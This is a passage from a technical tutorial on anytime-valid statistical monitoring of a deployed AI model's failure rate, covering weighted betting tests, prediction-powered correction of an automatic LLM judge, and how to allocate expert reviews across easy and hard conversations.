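Averaging this over all the conversations that might come next gives the current risk. The expected value of the weighted loss therefore equals the current risk at every step, even if the operator changes the review probabilities in response to earlier labels. For example, the operator may review more medical questions after the experts find two failures among them.

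An unbiased average is not enough for a valid conclusion, though. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, a 2026 paper that applies the same weights to selective audits, points out that ordinary confidence intervals are generally invalid when the audits adapt to earlier results. The betting game doesn't have this problem, because it only requires each round to be fair given the past. Xu and colleagues put the weighted loss in the place of the loss:

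Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(θ − RₜLₜ/qₜ)).

If the risk is at or above the limit θ, the expected factor is still at most 1, so the 5% guarantee holds here too. Xu and colleagues designed this game to calibrate sets of possible answers, but it works equally well for a plain failure rate.

A conversation that nobody reads raises the wealth exactly as much as one that an expert has read and approved, since the weighted loss is 0 in both cases. The game is still fair because a reviewed failure counts as 1/q instead of 1 and so reduces the wealth correspondingly more.

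### The origin in off-policy evaluation

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) combined these weights with the betting game in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. They trace the weights to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. They studied the *contextual bandit*, a system that is given a situation, picks an action at random with known probabilities and records the reward of that action only. One example is a news site that tries out different headlines. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the system's records to estimate how well a different rule for picking actions would have done.

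Monitoring fits this pattern, with reviewing a conversation and skipping it as the two actions. The records come from the operator's random draw, and the rule to evaluate is "review everything". Each record's weight is the probability of the action taken under "review everything" divided by its probability under the random draw. The weight is 1/q for a reviewed conversation, where q is the probability that the draw selected it for review, and 0 for a skipped one.

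Karampatziakis and colleagues bet on two things at once, the weighted reward and the weight itself, which must average 1. The second bet can correct for luck in the draw. If the draw happens to pick few conversations one week, the weighted loss will look low even though the assistant hasn't improved. One particular combination of the two bets multiplies the wealth by

1 + λₜ(Rₜ/qₜ)(θ − Lₜ),

so that a skipped conversation leaves it unchanged. If every conversation has the same review probability, this is just the original unweighted game, played on the reviewed conversations alone. With 5% review in the running example, it reaches 20 after an average of about 1,890 labels, compared with about 1,940 for the version of Xu and colleagues.

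The original purpose was "gated deployment", as Karampatziakis and colleagues call it. A company keeps a new policy in staging and evaluates it on the old policy's records. It switches to the new policy as soon as the evidence rules out that the old one is better.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, removed two restrictions by letting the probabilities change after every observation and allowing the largest possible weight to be unknown or even infinite. Xu and colleagues adapted their proof from this work, and *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses the same confidence sequences to compare policies. When the mix of test tasks differs from the mix the deployed system will face, Li and colleagues use similar weights in their test for unseen kinds of failure. This requires the ratio between the two mixes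 to be known and bounded.

### What the weights require

Every conversation must have a positive chance of review. A rule such as "review the 500 conversations with the highest suspicion score" gives some conversations a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and weighting the sample cannot correct for the conversations that are never reviewed. Waudby-Smith and colleagues rule out a popular family of bandit algorithms for the same reason: they choose deterministically. An operator can still use the suspicion score to set the review probabilities, as long as they all stay above zero.

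The recorded probability must also be the one that the draw actually used. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) formally assumes that the logged value equals the value passed to the randomization device. Suppose the log shows 5%, but a software fault loses one in five of the selected conversations at random and marks them as skipped. The true review probability is then 4%, and the weighted average comes out at four fifths of the correct value. An assistant that fails 3.5% of the time appears to fail 2.8% of the time, and the operator may wrongly certify it. The version in which skipped conversations leave the wealth unchanged is immune to this fault, because losing labels at random shrinks the expected gains and losses in the same proportion, but it would not be immune to a fault that affected failures more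 often than good conversations.

Finally, the draw must be independent of the label, given everything the operator used to set the probability. Cao states this condition for review rules that depend on the inputs. An expert who receives a long, confusing conversation and quietly swaps it for an easier one breaks the condition, because confusing conversations probably contain failures more often. Automating the draw helps only if the experts judge every conversation they receive.

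If a complaint arrives before the draw, the operator can treat it as part of the input and review every conversation with a complaint. The labels from these reviews have a weight of 1, and a random sample of the other conversations covers the failures that users missed.

### Certificates limit the bet, alarms do not

As before, the bet must be small enough to keep the wealth from becoming negative. In the certificate game of Xu and colleagues, the worst case is a reviewed failure with the smallest review probability, q. It multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ(1/q − θ), so the bet can be at most

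1/(1/q − θ).

With a limit of 3% and a smallest review probability of 5%, the highest allowed bet is 0.050. If the smallest probability is 0.1%, the highest allowed bet is 0.001. The operator must keep to this cap even if no item with the smallest review probability has ever failed.

In the alarm game, the weighted loss also takes the place of the loss:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(RₜLₜ/qₜ − θ)).

Here, a heavily weighted failure increases the wealth, and the worst case is a weighted loss of 0. The highest bet therefore stays at 1/θ, or 33.3, whatever the review probabilities are.

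The table compares three ways of allocating the same 500 reviews a week. The certificate column assumes the usual failure rate of 2.09%. The alarm column assumes that hard conversations fail 40% of the time, which brings the overall rate to 4.09%. Both columns use the best fixed bet that the rules allow.

| Review probability, easy | Review probability, hard | Highest bet for a certificate | Average time to a certificate | Average time to an alarm |
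|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.050 | 3.9 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 2% | 32% | 0.020 | 2.3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 49.1% | 0.001 | 43 weeks | 0.4 weeks |

Some targeting speeds up both claims, but in the third plan the experts read only nine easy conversations a week, and a failure among them would count as 1,000 failures. At the usual failure rate, they would find one such failure about every two years. The operator still has to bet as if one could appear at any time, so the certificate takes most of a year.

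The third plan raises the alarm quickly only because the extra failures are on hard conversations. If easy conversations began to fail 2.5% of the time instead, the experts would take more than four weeks on average to find the first such failure. At the bet used in the table, that one label would multiply the wealth by about 170, so a single verdict can trigger an alarm. The 5% guarantee still holds, but a second expert should probably check that verdict.

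Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid the cap by "mirroring", or giving the weights to good outcomes instead of failures, so that a large weight increases the wealth in the certificate game too. Mirroring works poorly in the running example because almost every conversation is good, so the wealth would swing with nearly every review. With 5% review, the certificate would take over two and a half years instead of 3.9 weeks. Adding the second bet of Karampatziakis and colleagues can cancel the swings, but this reproduces the game of Xu and colleagues, including its cap. The alarm needs no cap until the operator adds a model's guess of each loss to reduce the noise. The corrected loss can then become negative, so the alarm needs a cap as well.

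Large weights do more harm with some statistical methods than with others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work, describes simple bounds whose width grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. With these bounds, targeted sampling can be slower than plain random sampling. Betting methods do better because they respond to how much the weighted losses vary. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial in which most patients have a one-in-five chance of getting a new treatment and a small high-risk group has a one-in-1,000 chance. Nearly all the weights are 5, so an interval that depends on the largest weight, 1,000, would be much too wide. But as the third plan shows, betting doesn't remove the problem for certificates, so an operator who wants a certificate should set a minimum review probability.

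The operator could also avoid weights by tracking easy and hard conversations separately and combining the two intervals. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) analyses a simplified case with J groups of equal size and equal variability. The combined interval is at least √J times as wide as the interval from one pooled sample, so reaching a conclusion takes at least about J times as many labels. However, the operator gets a valid failure rate for each group and can recompute the overall rate if the mix of conversations changes. These benefits may justify the extra labels with two groups, but hardly with fifty.

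### When the reviews find no failures

Suppose the experts review conversations at random with equal probability and find nothing wrong. With the highest allowed bet, each clean label multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − θ). The operator can announce success after n clean labels if

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A conventional test with a fixed sample size has the same condition, because the left side is the probability that a system exactly at the limit produces n clean labels in a row. In this special case, being able to check the results at any time requires no extra labels. When the limit θ is small, n is about 3/θ.

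| Limit to certify | Clean labels needed | Time at 500 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 0.2 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 0.6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 115,000 years |

Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to certify a harm rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%. Among the eight evaluation suites Kaur checked, current benchmarks were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The last row of the table comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which uses it to show that testing alone can't establish extreme reliability.

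These counts are a best case, because an operator who makes the highest bet loses everything at the first failure. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance of getting through 29,956 reviews without a failure is only 74%. An operator who knows the true rate and chooses the best bet for it can continue after an occasional failure, but needs about 44,700 labels on average, or 89 weeks.

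Conventional tests also need more data after a failure. For a simulated walking robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trial runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. These figures are valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester who plans 45 runs and extends the test to 77 after seeing one failure has a 14.5% chance, rather than the intended 10%, of certifying a robot that fails exactly 5% of the time. In the betting game, the operator doesn't have to fix the number of labels in advance and can continue after a failure. At half the highest bet, certifying a failure rate below 3% takes 196 labels if none shows a failure and 242 if one does.

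Targeted review makes a clean certificate slower because, until someone finds a failure, the operator can't rule out that all the failures are in the group that the experts read least. With the highest allowed bet, the certificate takes about 3/(θq) conversations, where q is the smallest review probability. On a fixed budget, q is largest when all conversations are equally likely to be reviewed. If the experts instead read 2% of the easy conversations and 32% of the hard ones, the certificate for one in 10,000 takes 150 weeks instead of 60.

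Testers can learn about rare failures faster by trying to provoke them. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and the real figures for a given attack may be hard to find. The attack also only helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, so the operator still wouldn't know how often ordinary users encounter a failure.

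*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes another way to save labels: proving mathematically that some of the inputs can't cause a failure, so that testers need to sample only the rest. If a proof covered 90% of cases, a limit of one failure in 10,000 overall would correspond to one in 1,000 on the remaining tenth, and 2,995 clean labels would be enough. Nobody can prove this for free-form answers from a language model. But if the assistant answered most easy questions with fixed texts that experts had already approved for those questions, the operator could safely set the review probability for these answers to zero.

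## Using an automatic judge without trusting it

Random review leaves about 9,500 of each week's 10,000 conversations unread. An *automatic judge*, usually another language model, can score all of them. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the cost of an expert review in healthcare, law and finance at several dollars per case, compared with cents for a judge's verdict. But the judge may be wrong, and its errors may change when the assistant or its users change.

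### Filling in the missing labels

The tempting method is to use the expert's label where there is one and the judge's guess everywhere else. Statisticians call this *imputation*.

Suppose the judge guesses a 0.1% chance of failure for every easy conversation and 20% for every hard one. At the usual failure rates these guesses are right on average, so the judge is perfectly *calibrated*. Then an update makes the assistant fail on 40% of hard conversations, which raises the overall rate to 4.09%. The judge's guesses don't change and still average 2.09%. Using real labels for 5% of the conversations and the judge's guesses for the rest gives an estimate of 2.19%. An operator who plays the certificate game with these numbers and a bet of 0.313 will falsely announce a rate below 3% after about 1,340 conversations, less than a day's traffic. Collecting more conversations only narrows the interval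 around the wrong value.

Real judges have similar biases. Merad and colleagues had a language model judge 568 conversations from a public safety benchmark. It called 65.5% of them risky, while experts called 52.5% risky. Confidence intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone contained the experts' figure far less often than they should have. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (*Prediction-Powered E-Values*, 2025) found the same problem when estimating the prevalence of diabetes from survey answers, with a medical label for 1% of people. Imputing the missing labels gave a narrow interval that missed the true value.

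### Correcting the judge on the reviewed cases

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the reviewed cases to measure the judge's error and then subtracts that error. The estimate is

average guess over all cases + average of (loss − guess) over the reviewed cases.

After the update, the judge's guesses average 2.09%. On a random sample of 500 reviewed conversations, the guesses add up to about 10.5 failures, but the experts find about 20.5. The guesses are therefore 2 percentage points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 2.09% + 2% = 4.09%.

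Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method under the name "prediction-powered inference" in 2023. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron, in *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference*, relate it to control variates, an older technique for reducing noise in simulations.

For a monitor that updates after every conversation, we can make the same correction one case at a time. Let gₜ be the judge's guess, and let Lₜ, qₜ and Rₜ stand for the loss, the review probability and the review draw, as before. The *corrected loss* is

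Zₜ = gₜ + (Rₜ/qₜ)(Lₜ − gₜ).

The second term is the judge's error with inverse-probability weighting. The proof that the judge can't bias the result works as it did for the weighted loss. Over the review draw, the expected corrected loss is

(1 − qₜ) × gₜ + qₜ × (gₜ + (Lₜ − gₜ)/qₜ) = Lₜ.

The guess cancels out whether it was good, bad or malicious. The proof requires only that the operator fix the guess before the label can influence it. Engineers may retrain the judge on earlier labels as often as they like. But if they train it on a label and then record its guess for the same conversation, the error will look like zero and the correction will disappear.

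A bad judge does make the result noisier. With the same review probability q for every case, the variance of the corrected loss is

variance of the loss + ((1 − q)/q) × average squared error of the judge.

With 5% review, the judge's squared errors are multiplied by 19. This term is small if the judge is accurate, but an inaccurate judge can make it larger than it would be with no judge, in which case the operator needs more labels to reach the same conclusion.

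### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag and colleagues apply the correction to the evidence itself, so it works for many kinds of tests. They start from any e-process that multiplies one factor per case, such as the betting game. Write e(L) for the factor that the operator would use if the loss L were known. Their replacement is

e(gₜ) + (Rₜ/qₜ)(e(Lₜ) − e(gₜ)).

For an unreviewed case, this is the factor for the judge's guess. For a reviewed case, it works out to

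(e(Lₜ) − (1 − qₜ)e(gₜ))/qₜ.

The new factor's expected value over the review draw is e(Lₜ), by the same calculation as before. So if the original factors form a fair game under the null hypothesis, the new ones do too.

The new factor could be negative, though, and Ville's inequality requires that wealth never be negative. Suppose that e always lies between a and b, with a above 0. The worst case is a reviewed conversation whose true factor is a and whose guessed factor is b. The result is nonnegative if a ≥ (1 − q)b, or

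q ≥ 1 − a/b.

If the factors vary widely, the operator must therefore review often. To review rarely, the operator has to place smaller bets, which bring a and b closer together.

In the certificate game, the original factor is e(L) = 1 + λ(θ − L). This is linear in the loss, so correcting the factor is the same as correcting the loss:

e(g) + (R/q)(e(L) − e(g)) = 1 + λ(θ − g) − λ(R/q)(L − g) = 1 + λ(θ − Z).

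This is the factor of Xu and colleagues with the corrected loss in place of the weighted loss. If the guess is always 0, it reduces to the version without a judge. The two constructions are therefore the same method for a failure rate, but they differ when the factor isn't linear in the unknown label. Csillag and colleagues, for example, also use theirs to test whether one variable depends on another.

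For the certificate, a is 1 − λ(1 − θ) and b is 1 + λθ, so the review condition becomes λ ≤ 1/(1/q − θ). This is the same cap that applied without a judge. With 5% review and a 3% limit, the cap is 0.050.

Using a judge restricts an alarm's bet more. Without a judge, the bet could be as high as 33.3. With one, a reviewed good conversation that the judge had marked as a failure gives a strongly negative corrected loss, so the cap on the bet drops to 1/(1/q − 1 + θ), or 0.053. If the operator limits the judge's guesses to at most 20%, the corrected loss can't be as negative, and the cap rises to 0.26.

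### What a judge is worth in the running example

The next table shows how different judges affect the certificate when 5% of all conversations are reviewed at random, the failure rate is the usual 2.09%, and the bet is the best fixed one that the rules allow.

| Judge's guesses | Average number of labels to certify a rate below 3% |
|---|---|
| Always right | about 350 |
| 0.1% for easy conversations, 20% for hard ones | about 1,530 |
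| 3% for every conversation | about 1,890 |
| 0% for every conversation | about 1,940 |
| 20% for easy conversations, 0.1% for hard ones | about 4,100 |
| 50% for every conversation | about 17,000 |

The third row, the natural baseline, is the earlier game in which skipped conversations leave the wealth unchanged. Guessing 3% for every conversation produces the same game, because the guess equals the limit and an unreviewed conversation then multiplies the wealth by 1. The perfectly calibrated judge saves about 360 labels, or 19%, compared with this baseline. At 500 reviews a week, the certificate takes 3.1 weeks instead of 3.8.

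That is a modest gain for a perfectly calibrated judge. The judge gives every hard conversation a 20% chance of failure, so its score is off by 80 percentage points on each one that fails, which adds a lot of noise. Calibration keeps the average right, but to save many labels, a judge also has to tell failures from good answers within each group.

Even a judge that is always right doesn't eliminate the need for expert labels. If the operator knew the judge was always right, reaching a conclusion would take about 1,890 conversations, and experts would read 95 of them. But the operator has to keep the bet below the cap in case the judge misses a failure, so reaching a conclusion takes 350 labels on average. The bad judges in the last two rows would delay the certificate by weeks or months, but the same 5% guarantee would hold.

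The judge can also speed up an alarm when the judge's guesses are out of date. After the update that doubles failures on hard conversations, the judge still guesses 0.1% and 20%, but using it shortens the average time to an alarm from 3.5 weeks to about 2.5. The same guesses misled the operator completely under imputation.

Kilian and colleagues show that if the judge has scored far more cases than the experts have labeled, and the operator gives its scores the best possible weight, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true losses. As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed is multiplied by about the same factor, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels and a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. The calibrated judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.42, which corresponds to a saving of about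 17%, close to the 19% from the betting game.

Merad and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On the safety benchmark, where the correlation was 0.59, 100 expert labels plus the judge's verdicts were equivalent to 143 to 157 labels without the judge. The higher figures came from more elaborate sampling. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels and 1,000 judged cases were equivalent to about 1,100 labels alone.

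### The forest-cover test

Csillag and colleagues tested their e-values on a model that predicts which kind of trees cover a piece of land. The null hypothesis was that the model's error rate never exceeded its earlier level by more than a set tolerance. The monitor received true labels for about 0.5% of the cases. A second model predicted whether the first had made a mistake, and the researchers updated it with every new label.

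On a stream with no change, no method raised an alarm. On another stream, the researchers switched the true labels more and more often, which made the model's predictions wrong. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm much earlier than a monitor that used only the labeled cases, although both had the same labels. Imputation raised an alarm even earlier, before the error rate had crossed the limit. This false alarm had very strong apparent evidence, presumably because the second model's guesses were too pessimistic.

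This is good evidence that the correction matters, but weaker evidence of how much it helps in practice, because the drift was extreme. By the halfway point, the researchers were switching every label. A two-percentage-point rise in failures would be much harder to detect with so few labels, especially since the operator must bet very little when the review probability is 0.5%.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

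Zhang and colleagues add a judge to supervised risk monitoring, the method that compares a lower bound on the running risk with an upper bound on the risk before release. At each step the monitor receives a few labeled cases and a larger number of unlabeled ones. Its risk estimate for the step is

η × average guessed loss on the unlabeled cases + average of (true loss − η × guessed loss) on the labeled cases.

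The number η sets how much the monitor relies on the judge. When η is 0, the judge has no influence, and when it is 1, the formula makes the full correction described above. For every η, the guessed losses cancel on average as long as the labeled and unlabeled cases in a step come from the same distribution. Choosing the cases to label at random ensures this, but choosing the suspicious ones would not.

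The η with the lowest variance is

covariance of true and guessed loss / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the guessed loss),

where n is the number of labeled cases in a step and N the number of unlabeled ones. If the guesses are unrelated to the truth, the covariance is 0 and so is η. The operator doesn't know the covariance, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. Using only earlier steps makes η predictable, and the false-alarm guarantee survives a poor estimate.

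Relying on the judge widens the range of values that the confidence bound must allow for, even when the judge's guesses are good. A true loss lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, a range three times as wide at full reliance. Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate condition for when the judge helps, which a weak judge may not meet. In their tests with inaccurate judges, the version with a fixed η could be slower than using no judge, while the tuned version did about as well as using none.

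Their main experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Step at which the true running risk crossed the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm without a judge | about 800 | about 530 |
| Alarm with a judge | about 760 | about 500 |
| Reduction in delay after the crossing | about 20% | about 12% |

The image classifier received pictures with more and more noise, and a larger network acted as the judge. The language model answered multiple-choice and other benchmark questions, and from step 200 the questions were too hard for it.

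These gains are small. The judge saved about 40 labels in the first test and 30 in the second, and in both cases most of the delay remained. Its quality made a noticeable difference, as the average alarm times for the language-model task show:

| Judge | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with tuned η | Reduction in delay with tuned η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 | about 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 | about 13% |
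| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 | about 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 | about 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 | about 32% |

The last column compares the delay after step 280 with the 250 steps the monitor needed without a judge. Replacing the weakest judge with the strongest saved about 60 steps, while tuning saved 11 to 21. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would probably do better. But the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Every version would take longer at the 5% used in the running example.

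The monitored model can be its own judge. In the image test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong loss with a squared loss that depends on the model's stated confidence, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. The right-or-wrong loss wouldn't work here, because comparing the model's answers with themselves would show no errors.

### A judge that barely agreed with humans

In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge that a company had been using without such a check. The company's system turns questions about a customer table into database queries, and the judge, gpt-4o-mini, decided whether each query correctly answered its question.

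Two of the researchers labeled 234 cases, most of which the judge had flagged as wrong. The judge's agreement with the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.04, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On 200 randomly chosen cases, kappa was 0.42. The lower figure comes from a sample full of the judge's doubtful decisions, so it doesn't measure how the judge did on ordinary traffic.

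The 234 cases still make a good stress test. The researchers found 192 of the queries correct and 42 wrong. The judge flagged 148 of the correct ones (77%) and 36 of the 42 wrong ones. In about two thirds of the false flags, the judge rejected the query for including invalid grades because a preview of the results contained unusual but legitimate codes, such as "E" or "z".

If all traffic looked like this sample, imputation would give a failure rate near 79%, but the true rate is 18%. Prediction-powered inference would correct the bias, but the judge would be nearly useless because the correlation between its flags and the truth is only 0.08. Even with the best η, using the judge would save less than 1% of the labels. With η fixed at 1, using the judge would nearly double the number needed.

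Liu and colleagues also tested three possible replacements. The last column below applies the 1 − ρ² rule to the random sample. Its values are minimums because the correlation between two yes-or-no verdicts is never smaller than their kappa when kappa is positive.

| Judge | Kappa, 234 cases mainly from the flags | Kappa, 200 random cases | Labels saved on random cases, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
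| gpt-4o-mini (the original) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 18% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | 88% |

The savings assume unlimited judged cases and ignore the caps on bets, so an exact monitor would save less. Still, switching judges would save far more than any statistical refinement of the original judge. Changing the original judge's instructions helped only partly. Hiding the preview raised its kappa from 0.04 to 0.37, but it then missed 60% of the wrong queries.

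The price of a judge also matters. Liu and colleagues estimate that 1,000 verdicts cost $0.10 with Qwen on their own hardware and $30 with Opus. Zhang and colleagues' language-model test needs 16 verdicts per step, or 8,000 by step 500, which would cost $0.80 with Qwen and $240 with Opus. This saves about 30 labels, worth $150 if an expert label costs $5. Qwen is clearly worth using at that price, but Opus is worth it only if it saves more labels or if an earlier alarm is valuable in itself.

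Liu and colleagues' company now uses Qwen for routine cases. For important ones, it uses three judges and sends a case to a human only if they disagree. This raised kappa to 0.79 on the 90% of cases that the judges decided alone. But no human will review a failure that all three judges miss. To estimate how often that happens, the company would need to have humans review a random sample of the unanimous cases as well.

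### Exact and approximate guarantees

The e-values of Csillag and colleagues and the monitor of Zhang and colleagues keep their false-alarm limits at any sample size, but they need capped bets or wider ranges to do so. Kilian and colleagues avoid these drawbacks by using *asymptotic* confidence sequences, which approach exact ones as labels accumulate.

The guarantee is only asymptotic. Kilian and colleagues prove that if we count misses only from label m onward, the chance of ever missing the true value falls to the chosen error rate or below as m grows. We can't tell from the theorem how large m has to be. In most of their experiments they started counting at label 40, and they call any such choice arbitrary.

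Forty labels can be far too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2.09%, 40 random labels have a 43% chance of containing no failures. The observed variance is then 0, and the asymptotic interval without a judge shrinks to the single point 0%. An exact betting interval would still include rates of several percent.

Merad and colleagues' Python package, GLIDE, has the same weakness. Its monitors are asymptotic, and the recommended minimum is about 50 labels per batch. In the running example, 35% of such batches would contain no failures. Merad and colleagues checked the estimators on simulated data with a true rate of 55%, where this problem doesn't arise. A weekly batch of 500 labels would be safer, since it would contain about ten failures on average.

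The asymptotic approach of Kilian and colleagues has two advantages. It can start with a large archive of judged cases and then collect labels one at a time, whereas Csillag and colleagues' method needs every case to have some chance of review when it arrives. The asymptotic approach can also include a prior belief that the judge is accurate, which narrows the interval if the belief is right and widens it if it is wrong. This makes it attractive for a common failure with hundreds of labels. For a certificate about a rare failure, the exact methods seem clearly preferable, because the asymptotic approximation is worst early on, when an operator most wants to stop.

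### Monitoring with no new labels

Some methods need no new labels. Zhang and colleagues describe one by Schirmer and colleagues that uses labeled data from before release and only the judge's scores afterwards. It measures how often the judge flagged good cases in the labeled data and subtracts this from the share of cases the judge flags now. It uses the difference as a lower bound on the failure rate.

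Suppose the judge originally flagged 4% of all conversations, 1.5% correctly and 2.5% wrongly. If it later flags 9%, the method would put the failure rate at 6.5% or more. But that alarm would be false if the assistant were no worse than before and the judge were wrongly flagging 7.5% of conversations because users had changed how they write.

The method rules this out by assuming that the share of false flags is at most its original value plus the share of failures that the judge now misses. In this example the judge misses failures in 0.59% of conversations, so the highest permitted share of false flags is 3.09%. The operator can't check this assumption without labels, because the judge's output doesn't show which flags are false or which failures it missed. Zhang and colleagues write that the label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues also needs an assumption about the deployed model's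 calibration that is difficult to check. In their image test, the method of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm, while the monitors that used one label per step did.

A method between these extremes uses labels but doesn't require a random draw for each new case. In *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference Through Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025) have the judge give a set of verdicts containing "good", "failure" or both. They assume a known limit on how often the set leaves out the true verdict. The failure rate is then at most the share of sets that include "failure" plus that limit. If the limit is 1%, the operator can certify a failure rate below 3% only if the judge gives "good" alone for more than 98% of conversations.

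They also tested this on forest-cover data, using occasional labels to keep adjusting the sets, and again detected a harmful change much sooner than with the labels alone. But the miss rate is hard to know after conditions change. If a judge answers "good" for every conversation, its miss rate equals the failure rate, so the operator would need labels to find it, even though the monitor was supposed to estimate it.

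## Choosing which cases to review

When every conversation has a 5% chance of review, experts spend 90% of their time on easy conversations, which almost never fail. Moving some of those reviews to hard conversations makes the estimate more precise without adding reviews. But moving too many of them delays the certificate badly, as the earlier plans without a judge showed.

### The rule with the least variance

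For a given kind of conversation, let m be the average loss (the conditional mean) and s the standard deviation of the loss (the conditional standard deviation). If losses are 0 or 1, m is the failure rate and s is √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.032 for easy conversations and 0.4 for hard ones.

Suppose the judge's guess is exactly m. If nobody reviews the conversation, the corrected loss is m. If an expert reviews it, the corrected loss is m + (L − m)/q, where L is the true loss and q the review probability. The average squared distance from m is therefore q × s²/q², or s²/q. Since m itself differs between conversations, the total variance of the corrected loss is

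Var(m) + E[s²/q].

The operator can influence only the second term, the review part, and wants to make it as small as possible while keeping the average q at the review budget B. Raising q slightly for one kind of conversation lowers s²/q at a rate of s²/q². If this rate is higher for hard conversations than for easy ones, the operator gains by moving reviews to the hard ones. The gains stop when s²/q² is the same everywhere, so the best q is proportional to s:

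q = B × s/E[s].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (E[s])² ≤ E[s²/q] × E[q], so no plan within the budget can bring the review part below (E[s])²/B. The rule reaches this minimum as long as it never gives a probability above 1.

Survey statisticians have long used this rule, which they call Neyman allocation. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) applied it to settings where a machine-learning model helps choose which cases to label, and Xu and colleagues derived it for the betting game. Both versions also work when the judge's guesses are biased, with s replaced by the judge's root-mean-square error for each kind of conversation.

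In the running example, E[s] is 0.9 × 0.032 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.068. With a 5% budget, the experts should review 2.3% of easy conversations and 29% of hard ones, or about 208 and 292 a week. Hard conversations fail 200 times as often as easy ones but are only 13 times as likely to be reviewed, because s grows roughly with the square root of the failure rate when failures are rare. If the judge correctly predicted, with certainty, that every conversation in a group would fail, the formula would assign that group no reviews.

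Xu and colleagues' variance formula mistakenly uses the variance of the loss in place of Var(m). If experts review everything, the corrected loss equals the loss, so its variance is Var(m) + E[s²], but the printed formula adds E[s²] a second time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct term. The error doesn't affect the review rule, because the incorrect term doesn't contain q. In the running example, it overstates the variance by 17%, which makes the recommended bet about 15% too small.

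### Why the certificate needs a different split

The least-variance rule cuts the variance by a factor of 3.5, from 0.342 to 0.097, but it cuts the number of labels needed for the certificate by a factor of only 1.5, from about 1,530 to about 1,020. A reduction in proportion to the variance would have brought the number down to about 440. The table again uses the calibrated judge and the best fixed bet each plan allows.

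| Review probability, easy | Review probability, hard | Variance of the corrected loss | Highest allowed bet | Average number of labels for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.342 | 0.050 | 1,530 |
| 2.3% | 29.2% | 0.097 | 0.023 | 1,020 |
| 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.116 | 0.035 | 770 |

The reason is the limit on bets, which depends on the smallest review probability. With a variance of 0.097, the operator would like to bet about 0.09, but the highest allowed bet is 0.023, and the best allowed bet is slightly lower, at about 0.021. The experts review only 2.3% of easy conversations, so a failure in one of them counts as 43 failures and, at a bet of 0.021, wipes out 90% of the wealth. They find such a failure about once every five weeks.

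Reviewing 3.5% of easy conversations and 18.5% of hard ones gives a variance 19% above the minimum but permits a larger bet, so the certificate needs a quarter fewer labels than it does under the minimum-variance plan. The exact split matters little, because any plan that reviews between 3.5% and 4% of easy conversations needs about 760 to 770 labels.

Xu and colleagues present their rule as a way to maximise the growth rate, which seems to contradict these figures. But they maximise a simpler expression, because the growth rate itself is hard to handle. They replace ln(1 + x), the change in log wealth, by x − x², which is never larger than ln(1 + x) as long as x is at least −1/2. No single verdict may therefore cost more than half the wealth, so their result requires a best bet of at most

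1/(2/q − 2θ),

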